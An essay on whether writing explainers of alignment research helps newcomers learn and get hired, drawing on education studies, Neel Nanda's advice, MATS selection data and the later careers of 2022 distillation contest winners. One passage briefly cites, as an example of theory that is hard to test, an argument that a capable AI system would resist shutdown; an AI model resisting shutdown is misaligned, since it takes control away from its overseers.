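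The biggest doubt is about what the tests measure, which is mostly whether students have understood the text. A researcher also has to find a question, notice that a result is wrong and know when to give up on an approach. Experiments on skills, such as troubleshooting circuits or carrying out an inquiry, have mostly found no benefit from explaining. The one exception Lachner and colleagues list is a study of circuit troubleshooting, and three later attempts with the same materials did not reproduce its result. If explaining teaches ideas better than it teaches procedures, writing about experiments is a poor way to learn to run them.

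The only evidence from alignment itself is testimony. In a comment on *Call For Distillers*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes recalled that when he decided to learn about the field, he first spent a few months "creating unoriginal pedagogy", which he called "a great way to learn". He also suspected that he had learned more from writing up a later project, which took much of five months, than anyone would learn from reading it. Byrnes set out to produce teaching material from the start, and explaining works best under that condition in Kobayashi's data. But his account is a single success story, with no comparison to other ways he could have spent those months.

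### Mini-projects

Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS, recommends a different order in his guide to mechanistic interpretability (updated in 2025), a field that tries to understand AI models by examining their internal workings. He says newcomers should spend at most a month on the basics, during which they write a small language model from scratch, learn the main techniques well enough to code them, skim many papers and read at least one with care. Next come two to four weeks of throwaway research projects lasting one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, drop most of what they start, and write up the sprints that went well. Nanda thinks "academic types" often make the mistake of reading for months before they write any code.

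His reasoning is about feedback. People learn a skill by trying it and finding out how they did, so they learn fastest where they find out soonest. He sorts the skills of research accordingly:

- Within minutes or hours, a newcomer can learn whether an experiment runs, whether the code has an obvious bug, and what a single result seems to mean.
- It takes days to get feedback on a conceptual grasp of the field or on a write-up, and longer to find out whether the write-up is really clear to other people.
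- Choosing the next experiment and knowing when to abandon a direction take weeks.
- Coming up with good research ideas takes months, because the researcher has to carry an idea out before learning whether it was any good.

Nanda advises beginners to start at the top of this list and work around the skills they lack. Those who can't yet think of a good question should borrow one from a mentor or extend a published paper. He suggests, for example, reproducing the finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request. Trying the method on another model is easy because the same data will do, but applying it to a different behaviour is harder. Either way, the newcomer finishes within days and then spends at least an hour working out what went wrong.

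Running experiments gives much more feedback than writing an explainer. Someone who gets one informative result every half-hour will have 48 after three eight-hour days, and Nanda would like to see a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick. Kwa spent three days on an explainer and got a few exchanges with Wentworth, who was unusually willing to answer. Mistakes are also harder to gloss over in code. A writer can describe a method fluently with one step wrong, and a friendly reader may not notice. Someone who reproduces the method with the same step wrong will often get the wrong numbers, though not always, and Nanda warns at length about results that look right but aren't.

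Nanda has supervised many newcomers, which gives his guide some weight, but nobody has compared people who followed his sequence with similar people who didn't. One experiment gives some reason for caution. Students learning about photosynthesis from a simulation understood it better after direct instruction than after solving problems themselves, and having the problem-solvers also explain it made no difference. Instruction may be quicker for ideas that other people have already worked out, which is presumably why Nanda's sequence starts with a month of it.

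The write-ups he postpones are reports of the newcomer's own results. During the first month, he still wants newcomers to write out what a paper does, what problem it addresses and why anyone wrote it. They should also describe each main technique in their own words and get the description criticised, by a language model if nobody else is available. This takes about an hour, and they don't need to publish it. Going by the experiments, the exercise has most of the features that help: the learner knows about it in advance, tries to put the idea in their own words, gets feedback, and still has time to return to the source. The other two and a half days spent on an explainer would need some other justification.

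### When there is no experiment to run

Nanda's argument depends on his description of interpretability as an empirical science. A newcomer to Wentworth's kind of theory has no model to run, but mathematics can also give quick feedback. Checking that no weights select the policy (1.5,1.5) takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the answer is as definite as any experimental result. For a theoretical mini-project, a newcomer could take one theorem, drop its conditions one at a time and look for a counterexample to each weakened version. With Wentworth's result, a newcomer who can program could generate random sets of policies and search them for efficient ones that are optimal under no weights. The search would find plenty within seconds, and the newcomer would then have to work out why.

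Rogers-Smith's plan similarly puts mathematical research first, with distillation only as the fallback. That order seems right for this kind of theory, because most of what a writer would learn from explaining a theorem comes from rebuilding it and looking for where it fails, and they can do both before deciding whether to write an explainer.

But a lot of alignment theory isn't mathematical. An argument that a capable AI system would resist shutdown may have no formal statement to check, and today's models may differ too much from the system it describes for an experiment to settle it. Often the best available check is whether the person who made the argument recognises it in someone else's words and can answer the objections. Writing an explainer gets a newcomer this feedback about as quickly as anything can. Byrnes also pointed out that someone who tries to understand an idea in order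 to teach it may notice that the original is wrong, and at that point they are doing research. So the case for starting with explainers is strongest in conceptual work, where Rogers-Smith recommended it.

Some people worry that short projects teach newcomers to be shallow. In an online discussion of MATS, one mentor said that a large majority of the projects at the fellowship's latest poster session were fairly shallow. The mentor accepted that three months is too short to finish deep work, but saw few projects even heading towards it. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and had produced a few blog posts but nothing very impressive. The internship seemed to have encouraged deeper thinking later on, though the mentor found it hard to say how much it had helped.

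These are one person's impressions, and they concern projects many times longer than Nanda's. If three months is too short to gain depth, five days certainly is. Nanda would probably agree, since he sets aside two to four weeks in total for mini-projects and wants people to move on to longer work as soon as something looks promising. He also warns them against switching between ideas so quickly that they never learn to get unstuck.

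But the mentor blamed career incentives as well as length. Fellows' careers benefit most from work that outsiders can easily recognise, so they choose projects that will produce some, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. Unlike a mini-project that is thrown away, a published explainer is subject to this pressure. Its author has a reason to stop once the post reads well, which can be well before they understand the argument.

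## What does an explainer show a mentor or employer?

A mentor choosing a few people from a long list of applicants hasn't seen any of them work, and has to guess from something they have already made how they would do at a different task. An explainer can be that work sample. How much a mentor can learn from it depends on how hard it is to fake, how easy it is to check, and how closely the skills used to write it match those the job requires.

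### What makes a work sample informative

Made-up numbers show why these conditions matter. Suppose one applicant in ten would do good research, and that 60% of those applicants and 20% of the rest would submit a good explainer. Out of 100 applicants, 6 of the 10 who would do good research and 18 of the other 90 would submit one. In this example, a good explainer raises the chance that an applicant would do good research from 10% to 25%. That is enough to justify an interview, but a mentor who accepted applicants on the explainer alone would be wrong three times in four.

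Now suppose that half of the weaker applicants can also submit a good explainer, because a friend or a language model helps them. Then 45 weaker applicants submit good explainers alongside the same 6 stronger ones, and the chance falls to about 12%. A good explainer is now almost no evidence of research ability, even though it reads as well as before. The same happens if the mentor can't tell a correct explanation from one that is merely fluent. If writing explainers had nothing to do with research ability, both groups would succeed equally often, and even a brilliant explainer would leave the chance at 10%.

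Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, similarly describes hiring as an uncertain bet. Managers have little information and every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so managers rely on signals that are hard to fake.

### Reading an explainer as evidence

Explainers are easy to check if the reader already knows the source. Someone who knows the theorem Kwa explained could see in a minute or two whether a newcomer had noticed the condition about mixing policies. A newcomer who included the (1.5,1.5) counterexample would show that they understood the theorem well enough to find where it fails. A new worked example is also much stronger evidence of understanding than an accurate summary, since the writer can't have copied it from the source.

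A mentor or employer can see from an explainer how clearly someone writes, though an expert may misjudge whether a newcomer could follow it. A finished explainer also shows some persistence, but readers can't tell how much. They know that Kwa spent three days on his only because he told them.

It is harder to tell who did the thinking. A stranger reading Kwa's post can't see which points he worked out alone and which came from his exchanges with Wentworth, but Wentworth can. The researcher whose work a beginner explains therefore learns more about the beginner than any other reader does, which supports Wentworth's advice to approach researchers with an explainer of their public work.

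Even that researcher learns little about some of the skills that matter most. Someone else has already chosen the question and decided that the answer was good enough to publish. An explainer doesn't show whether its writer could pick a question worth several months of work, design an experiment, or give up on an idea that isn't working. These are mostly the skills that Nanda thinks people learn slowest.

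According to SERI, MATS used distillation to assess people in its first trial, and Hubinger picked the posts. Participants also had to extend their post, so he could see whether they had anything to add.

A year later, SERI asked applicants for the winter 2022 cohort to answer questions set by particular mentors, including Vivek Hebbar. In one exercise from *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, people read 10 to 100 pages about a research agenda and write two summaries of at most 100 words, followed by the key points. The first gives the main idea, and the second gives the properties the world must have for the idea to work. The stated purpose was "largely to identify good technical distillers", with "some signal for researchers" as a further benefit. The second summary is more revealing because researchers often leave such assumptions out, as Wentworth did with mixing.

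### What selectors ask for

Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their resume. It lists the blog post separately from research, so a good explainer seems to qualify. This is the most encouraging statement for explainer writers from any of these selectors, but Anthropic doesn't say how much a post counts, and candidates for technical roles still have to code live in interviews.

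MATS tells applicants that mentors want evidence that someone can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. It suggests publications, blog posts, open-source projects "and other substantial research contributions". The word "other" implies that the blog posts should contain research too. An explainer of a hard paper could still show quick learning, especially if the writer was new to the subject.

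MATS (2026) was more specific in a post for people considering the summer cohort. Its ideal applicant for technical work knows the field about as well as someone who has finished an introductory course, and has done technical research before, generally at postgraduate level. An explainer is decent evidence of that knowledge, but it doesn't replace research experience. MATS encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion.

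Anthropic's interpretability team wants original work. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. An earlier call for applicants to the team listed replicating published results and running experiments as examples of suitable experience. The company also wants people who can teach colleagues what they have learned and who like writing up their own results, even null ones. A good explainer of other people's papers shows the team that an applicant can explain research, but doesn't show original work.

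Nanda tells newcomers that public research output is their best credential, because it proves they can do research and do interesting things. He means original work, and he considers a record of finishing whole projects the best sign of research skill. He thinks a blog post is a fine format to start with.

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda asks them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and then send a write-up. They get up to two more hours for a summary, and he warns them not to rush the writing. His ideal application "teaches me something new" about a hypothesis, with evidence for and against it. An explainer of a paper he already knows would be unlikely to teach him anything new, however clear it was.

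An explainer might be more useful for starting a conversation. Nanda advises people contacting a researcher to show that they have engaged with the researcher's work, and to ask first for a chat rather than mentorship. An explainer of that work shows this, though Nanda's example is research that builds on it.

Two applicants' accounts suggest that mentors mostly follow these criteria. One applicant interviewed with many mentors for the summer 2024 cohort and received five offers. The mentors asked most about two research projects, one on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and one on testing how autonomously models can act. They asked little about the applicant's survey paper on AI deception, which is closer to an explainer.

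The other applicant, in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), had three research papers in other fields but nothing on AI safety on their resume. They got into an OpenAI safety stream and thought they got the interview mainly because of a written answer about research ideas. They advise others to propose something original and detailed rather than a follow-up that a paper already suggests. They had also spent a long time reading the interviewer's past papers, which never came up. A beginner who explains a mentor's old paper to impress them could waste time in the same way, since researchers' interests change.

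But the 25-minute interview began with a short presentation of a paper that the applicant had received only the day before. That is close to a spoken explainer, and it avoids much of the doubt about a published one because the interviewer chooses the paper, limits the time and can ask questions. Someone who has written several explainers would probably be better prepared for this, even if the interviewer had read none of them.

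Theory is again the most promising area for explainers. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised tests of research judgement and technical skill, while theory applicants go straight to questions from particular mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs. The stream's mentor estimates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, and warns that a mathematician without any philosophy may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. An explainer of Wentworth's theorem could show both skills if it stated the missing condition, proved that it was needed, and discussed whether real AI systems satisfy it.

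### The MATS selection data

Selectors may say they want one thing and reward another. The most detailed figures on this come from an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026. Its 31 short reports draw on anonymised applications, mentors' ratings and other records from several cohorts. The analysis is not on MATS's own website, and it mentions saving notes to "project memory", which suggests that a language model generated at least part of it. MATS's page on the summer cohort gives the same numbers of fellows (120) and mentors (100) and also describes admission in several stages. This is consistent with the analysis being a genuine internal document, but MATS does not appear to have confirmed its findings.

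About 2,200 people applied for that cohort. In the empirical track, a language model scored applicants' materials, and a weighted total of the scores mostly decided whose applications reached the mentors. Someone had set the weights by judgement. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, one of the reports, compares them with the weights that best predict whether at least one mentor put an applicant on a list of people to accept:

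| Score | Weight in use | Weight that best predicts mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The second set of weights comes from 480 applicants, of whom mentors listed only 65, and it predicts the mentors' choices only slightly better than the first. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but research skills carry the most weight in both columns. If clear writing counts as a soft skill and all the scores use the same scale, one extra point for writing adds 0.15 to an applicant's total. One extra point for research skills adds 0.50 if the research is directly relevant, or 0.30 if it is in a distant field, where it counts at 60% of its value.

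According to *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, soft skills helped applicants with mentors who work on controlling and overseeing AI systems, but slightly hurt applicants with mentors who measure what AI systems can do. Interpretability mentors gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills.

None of this shows that the mentors chose well. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* addresses that by comparing fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them during the fellowship. The application data included a coding-test score, education and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Together, these accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. The accompanying text wrongly puts the figure below 25% in all three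 cohorts, when this is true of only the first.

Even the low figures are probably too high. Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data, and the later two calculations used at least seven features. Among 67 people, seven columns of random numbers would account for about 11% of the variation on average.

However, mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. If nearly everyone in a group has a strong research record, differences in their records can't explain much of the difference in their performance, even if having a record matters a great deal among applicants as a whole. CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, is fairly hard to fake and very easy to check. High scorers were more likely to get in, but among fellows the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This may be partly because the fellows' scores were also similar to each other. Another possible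 reason is that short coding problems don't resemble research very closely.

Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found something similar in programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD. None of the information about applicants, separately or together, predicted how they performed in the programme or how much research they later did. This held even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths.

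Publication record is the application feature closest to public writing, and the MATS reports disagree about how well it predicts performance. The summary of the MATS analysis calls it the "most consistent signal" across cohorts and recommends keeping it in the application. The detailed report on mentors' ratings concludes that no feature was a consistently strong predictor, and reviewers had scored publication record in only two of its three cohorts. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* supports the summary more, since publication record was the strongest single predictor of later publications in both of those cohorts. But only 23 of the fellows in those two calculations had published, and people who have already published papers can be expected to publish more. The evidence doesn't show that a publication record predicts good research in general, let alone that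 a record of explainers would.

There is better evidence that selectors look for something an explainer probably can't show. Some mentors in the summer 2026 round tested applicants for research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 people. Mentors listed 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. Test scores barely correlated with the weighted total from the rest of the application, so the test seems to measure something reviewers couldn't find in a record of past work. An explainer probably wouldn't reveal it either, since its writer starts with a question someone else has already chosen and answered.

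The analysis also found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference. This may help people who write explainers, because a researcher who has corrected three drafts of someone's explainer has some basis for deciding whether to recommend them.

The signalling claim is therefore plausible only in a limited form. A good explainer can get a beginner a conversation or an interview, and it can support an application that also includes research. The MATS analysis doesn't measure explainers separately, so nobody knows whether people who write good ones do better research than other applicants. In 2022, Steven Byrnes encouraged grant-makers to be impressed by good teaching material even when it isn't original, and suspected that they already were. Of the selectors' statements, Anthropic's remark about blog posts comes closest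 to supporting his suspicion.

### When rewriting looks like copying

An explainer may also count against its author. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* warned that rewriting a single source can look like plagiarism or intellectual laziness, even with proper citations. Plagiarism covers ideas as well as words, and readers have no settled expectations for a "distillation" as they do for a book review or literature review. The commenter compared the writer to a painter who exhibits a copy of a Van Gogh. Viewers may conclude that the painter has no ideas, even if the copy is honestly labelled.

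The warning came from experience. The commenter had rewritten a chapter of *The Handbook of the Biology of Aging* for a personal blog, using livelier language, fuller examples and a slightly different structure, and had credited the original author with the ideas. The piece remained unpublished. When the commenter described the plan on a Reddit forum for academics, users heavily downvoted the post. Several called the plan theft, and some said anyone who would consider it was unfit to be a graduate student.

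The first version of the post used the word "publish", which many readers apparently took to mean publication in a journal under the commenter's own name. The commenter corrected this and explained it repeatedly, but most replies stayed hostile. The commenter advised people to be extremely careful, check with the original author, and consider keeping distillations private.

Another reader found this hard to believe. The reader thought one sentence at the top naming the researcher and linking to the work would almost always be enough, perhaps with a line about why the work was exciting. Academics generally like it when people try to understand their work.

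The reader and the Reddit commenters may be describing different audiences. The reader was imagining a researcher reading a finished post about their own work. The commenters were strangers reacting to a plan, in the kind of thread an angry minority can easily dominate, and they weren't choosing alignment researchers. Wentworth and MATS had both asked people for explainers, so an accusation of plagiarism seems unlikely in alignment if the writer names the source clearly. The risk is more serious for someone who may later apply to a university department where nobody has heard of distillation.

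The suspicion of laziness is harder to dismiss, because a selector could think the writer was lazy without thinking they were dishonest. The ageing chapter kept most of its source's structure and all of its ideas, so a reader couldn't easily tell how much thought the writer had put into it. A writer can avoid this by stating near the top which examples, objections and corrections are new, and which of those came from the original researcher. A mentor with five minutes can then go straight to the new parts.

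## What became of people who began by writing explainers?

If writing explainers helps people get into alignment research, the writers' later careers should show it. A count that includes the people who never got into the field has to start from a list made before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. The student distillation contest that the Berkeley group ran in 2022 left such a list.

### The 2022 contest

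Entrants chose a piece of alignment research, said which of its ideas they wanted to clarify, and wrote a clearer explanation. The rules in *Calling for Student Submissions* also required a new example or application. Entrants could add their own solution to the problem the research addressed. The suggested sources included posts by Wentworth and Hubinger and a long technical report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Only students could enter, because the organiser wanted to build up university groups.

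The organiser collected expressions of interest from 165 people and received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates and revised versions. Thirty of the interested people were at Berkeley, but only five entries came from there. The entrants were therefore an unusual group even before judging, because they had finished an entry and most of the people who expressed interest had not.

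Five judges who worked in alignment split the entries so that two of them scored each one. They gave points for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and could add any number of points for other strengths. They also gave each entry an overall mark out of ten, independent of the rubric. To correct for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from someone who averaged 40 became 1.25. This works if the judges' batches were equally good, which is a fair assumption with about 19 entries each.

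Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked them by adding together their placings from the two judges, and also reviewed entries on which the judges had disagreed. One of these had seemed divisive only because of an error in the recorded scores, and it won $500. The 17 prizes were a first, a second, six of $500 and nine of $250. Three more entrants received honourable mentions.

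The judging was careful for a student contest, but it didn't guarantee accuracy. A reader had spotted a mistake in the winning explainer before the results came out.

The winning explainer was by Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, and covered Wentworth's work on selection theorems, which are mathematical results about what kind of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. The organiser asked Wentworth for feedback afterwards and reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS. This judgement was probably Wentworth's own, and he was well placed to make it because the explainer was about his research. The organiser reported no such assessment of anyone else, so it is unclear how many of the losing entrants, if any, were also at that level.

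The organiser also said that people asked for the winners' names in order to invite them to events, and that on several occasions someone wanted recommendations of promising students for mentorship or other opportunities. This is direct evidence that a good explainer can lead to opportunities. However, each of these students also had a prize and, in effect, the endorsement of two alignment researchers, which a newcomer who posts an explainer on LessWrong does not have.

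### Where the winners went

The organiser's announcement named the eight people who won $500 or more, and a separate page listed the other nine winners. According to their public profiles, four of the eight now work in AI safety.

| Winner | University in 2022 | Prize | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Khoja | UC Berkeley | First | Technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety |
| Gabriel Wu | Harvard | Second | Alignment research at OpenAI |
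| Callum McDougall | Cambridge | $500 | Founded ARENA; interpretability research at Anthropic, then Google DeepMind |
| Harrison Gietz | Louisiana State | $500 | Ran a research fellowship; investigates AI grants at Longview |
| Jasper Day | Edinburgh | $500 | Not traced |
| Sasha Sato | UC Berkeley | $500 | Not traced |
| Chinmay Deshpande | Harvard | $500 | Not traced |
| Yash Dave | UC Berkeley | $500 | Not traced |
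| Nine others | Various | $250 | Not traced |

AI Frontiers' author profile, *Adam Khoja*, lists Khoja's current job, and the posts on his LessWrong account, adamk, show some of what he did between the winning explainer and that job. He first posted a survey of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, then a summary of one term of a Berkeley programme in which students do supervised alignment research. Later he posted about a paper he had co-written on whether tests of AI safety mostly measure a model's general capability. Advocates of distillation would hope for this progression from explaining one person's idea to surveying a literature to publishing research, but it is also roughly what any able student's output might look like between university and a first research job.

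Wu wrote a prize-winning explainer of a machine-learning paper on small changes that fool a classifier whatever image they are applied to. Before joining OpenAI, he took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard, where he also directed the AI safety student team. MATS now lists him as a mentor in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team, so he helps choose applicants.

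McDougall did more explaining after the contest than any other winner. Within months he was running the distillation practicum with Hallgren. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Callum McDougall*, he describes founding ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical safety work, spending about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team, and moving to similar work at DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, a research engineer at DeepMind, lists him as first author of the 2025 technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the inside of Google's open models.

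ARENA is a full-time bootcamp of four or five weeks, now in its ninth round. McDougall wrote its coding tutorials, which are explainers that ask readers to build and test things as they go. This gives readers much of the feedback that Nanda wants beginners to have. Writing such a tutorial also requires working code. If writing explainers helped McDougall get into two leading labs, the whole curriculum probably helped far more than the contest entry.

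Gietz took a different direction. According to *Harrison Gietz*, a staff profile by the grant-maker Longview, he took part in research programmes at MATS and the Center for AI Safety and published work on the robustness of machine-learning systems. He then directed the ERA Fellowship and co-directed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, where he helped support more than 40 research projects. He now assesses AI grants. This is a career in AI safety, but only partly the research career described in the placement claim.

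At least four of the eight main prizewinners (50%) therefore work in AI safety, three of them as researchers. The minimum is 24% for all 17 prizewinners and 8% for all 48 entrants. The true shares could be much higher, because the people not counted may also work in AI safety.

The four untraced winners are less likely to be working in the field, because tracing people through staff profiles finds those who were hired and misses those who gave up. None of the eight winners has a public record of leaving the field, but people seldom announce that they have left, so all four of the untraced winners could have done so.

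The four winners and their employers also leave the contest out of these biographies, which instead mention degrees, fellowships, student groups and published research. People naturally drop a student prize from a short biography once they have something better to include, so the omission doesn't mean the prize never mattered. But each winner had several other credentials by the time they were hired, any of which might have got them the job.

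### Careers outside the contest

The list is better evidence of how often this route works than individual stories are, but the stories show when in their careers people wrote explainers.

Byrnes is the clearest case of a newcomer who started this way. He spent his first months writing unoriginal teaching material and is now an established alignment researcher. He could not have learned the field alone like this without already having some of the qualities that make a good researcher. The people in the contest table were officially newcomers too. The organiser reported that most of the Berkeley entries came from students who had never been in contact with the local group, and one of those students won $500.

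Liam Carroll trained in research before he began writing explainers. According to Gradient Institute's page *Liam Carroll*, he completed a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Melbourne in 2021. Daniel Murfet supervised his thesis on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain why neural networks work on data they have not seen. Later, while working independently on a grant, he co-wrote papers on how small models develop in stages during training and wrote many posts distilling the theory for the AI safety community. In his current job, he uses the same theory to build tools for checking that AI systems are safe.

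Carroll's biography mentions his explainers, unlike the contest winners' biographies, so he or his employer must think they count for something. But he had already done two years of mathematics and written a thesis on the subject, so the posts can hardly have taught him the basics. They brought the theory to people who lacked his background. A beginner who wrote similar posts without that training would be skipping the harder part of what Carroll did.

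Mark Xu is a similar case, and Wentworth expected others to follow his path from distilling into research. In 2022 a commenter on the contest's announcement suggested working with "current distillers, such as Robert Miles or Mark Xu". But by then Xu had written the ELK report with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, and the organisers had put it on the list of things for students to explain. Working alongside Christiano, as Xu did in the adjunct role, probably mattered a good deal. A student explaining a published post gets very little of that contact.

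Explaining became Euan McLean's job. *Euan McLean*, a staff profile at the research organisation FAR.AI whose latest entries date from June 2024, describes him as a communications specialist. He had a PhD in theoretical particle physics and had worked as a machine-learning engineer and a strategy researcher. He also wrote scripts for a popular physics YouTube channel. His stated aim was to reduce "interpretive labor" in alignment, which is close to what Olah and Carter meant by research debt.

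McLean's case shows that an organisation was willing to pay for explanatory writing, at least when the writer also had a doctorate and engineering experience. He didn't begin with explainers, so his case isn't evidence that writing them gets beginners hired. His profile also lists three research papers, including one on whether Go-playing programs can be defended against opponents that exploit their blind spots. This suggests that people who write for a research team can end up contributing to its research.

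The 2023 AISafety.info writing fellowship could have provided a second fixed list of people to follow. There seems to be no published account of what its fellows did next. A paragraph on each would be enough to show whether the work was an on-ramp to research, as the organisers had described it.

### What usually happens to fellowship alumni

Whether half of eight people is a lot depends on what happens to similar people who never wrote an explainer. No figures exist for that group, and the closest available ones are for alumni of competitive fellowships, who have already got much further than a typical newcomer.

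In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships that might lead directly to a job, including MATS, ERA and the AI governance fellowship GovAI. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another 4.5%, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

The 80% is a rough figure, as Clay pointed out. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and no formal definition of working in AI safety, and told one surprised commenter that the method was "eyeballing it a bit". Several biases probably push the figure up. The profiles came only from people who had mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to mention it. The dataset also included people still in a fellowship, who would count as working in the field unless Clay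 removed them first.

Even if the true figure is 60%, it changes how the contest results look. Gietz took part in MATS, and people who get into a programme like that will probably stay in AI safety for a while whatever they wrote beforehand. If writing an explainer makes a difference, it is more likely to do so by helping people get a place. Clay's data can't show whether it does, because they don't record who had written one. In those data, only 12.4% of people had done another AI safety fellowship first, so most had come in by some other route. For some of them, that route may have included explainers, along with degrees, jobs, bootcamps and research papers.

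The unsigned analysis of selection at MATS includes an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. Some of its employment figures are hard to believe. In the breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). These figures are compatible only if most people had two employers or many jobs were counted in both columns. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more.

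The survey was also voluntary, and according to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Nearly a third of the 106 alumni were from the two most recent cohort groups and had had little time to leave the field or publish. About 36% of these recent alumni reported a publication since the programme, compared with 77% of the earlier alumni. The survey is therefore a worse baseline for contest winners than Clay's dataset.

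The survey is more useful on how alumni think MATS helped them. Thirty-two credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger resume, 24 with professional connections, 21 with a reference from their mentor and 13 with individual support from MATS staff. Skills were the most common answer, although according to the written commentary, connections and resumes dominate the list and people named skills less often. The commentary is right only if you add the resume, connections and reference together, which makes 75 mentions. Some respondents may have chosen more than one of these, so the total can't be read as a number of people.

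An author working alone can get some of these benefits from an explainer, which may improve their understanding and gives them something to put on a resume. Connections and references depend on somebody influential reading it and taking an interest. The contest brought a little of that interest through its judges and the requests for winners' names, and a researcher who comments on several drafts also provides some.

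### Why the careers don't show cause

The contest was designed to find talented people, which makes it a poor test of whether explainers create opportunities. Suppose 12 of the 48 entrants were going to end up in AI safety whatever happened, and the judges gave eight of those 12 a prize. Then eight of the 17 prizewinners, or 47%, would end up in the field, compared with four of the 31 others, or 13%. Winners would seem more than three times as likely to enter the field, even though the contest had not changed anyone's career.

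These invented figures don't require especially perceptive judges. The judges had two marks from alignment researchers for every entry and were trying to reward depth and originality, so it would be strange if they did no better than chance. The better they were at spotting ability, the less the winners' careers can show about the contest's effect on them. If Khoja really was ready for SERI MATS in the summer of 2022, he might have got into AI safety without the contest.

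Besides having ability, many of the winners attended universities with active AI safety groups, where they could meet people in the field without winning anything. Berkeley students sent in five of the 48 entries and won three of the eight biggest prizes, and Harvard students won two more. Gietz was at Louisiana State, which is not an obvious place to find an alignment career, so a prize, or just learning that outsiders thought his work was good, may have made more difference to him. He would be a good person to ask.

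Interest also matters, because someone who spends part of the exam season writing about selection theorems is already more committed than most students and would probably have looked for other ways in. It is also unclear who belongs in the group. Hobbhahn (2022) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, a long account of the ELK report, nearly three weeks after the contest closed. He said the contest had inspired it, but he considered it more of a summary than a distillation. Someone who decides afterwards whether to count such people can easily make explainers look more or less successful.

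### Comparisons that would help

An obvious improvement would be to trace the entrants who didn't win. Some put their entries online. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, for example, retells the ELK problem as a story about a king who trains a three-headed dog to protect his gold from birds. The king can't tell whether the head that answers his questions is reporting what the dog knows or only what the king would believe. A researcher could match entries like this to their authors, and the organiser presumably kept a record of all 48.

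The most informative comparison would be between people who barely won a prize and people who barely missed one. There were probably 20 finalists, the 19 who had impressed both judges and the one with the misrecorded score, which matches the total number of prizes and honourable mentions. If so, the people with honourable mentions were the near misses, and their later careers should differ little from those of the lowest $250 winners except through the effect of the prize. But three people on one side and a handful on the other are too few to show much, and an honourable mention also helps a resume.

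A comparison of this kind would also measure only the effect of winning a prize, since everyone near the line had written an explainer. It would leave open whether writing one had helped any of them, which is what most newcomers want to know.

Judging whether writing explainers helped people's research careers would require a comparison with people who spent the time on something else. A contest held a few months before the distillation contest offers a rough comparison. The Alignment Research Center had asked for original proposals for solving the ELK problem, and *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports prizes for eight of the 25 people who submitted them. That is 32%, close to the distillation contest's 35%, and both contests involved some of the same material. If the people who submitted ELK proposals had much better research careers ten years on, that would be a point in favour of trying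 research first.

The ELK contest would be a weak comparison, however. Its largest award in that round was $20,000, eight times the first prize at Berkeley, and entrants did not have to be students, so it probably attracted people with more experience. Attempting to solve an open problem also takes more confidence than explaining it. The differences that already existed between the two groups in 2022 could easily be larger than any effect of what they wrote.

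Random assignment would get rid of these differences. The Berkeley organiser could have offered extra help and reminders to a randomly chosen half of the 165 interested people, then followed both halves. But suppose the help had raised the share who finished an explainer from 20% to 50%, and finishing one had doubled a person's chance of a research job from 10% to 20%. The half offered help, about 82 people, would then have produced only two or three more researchers than the other half, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

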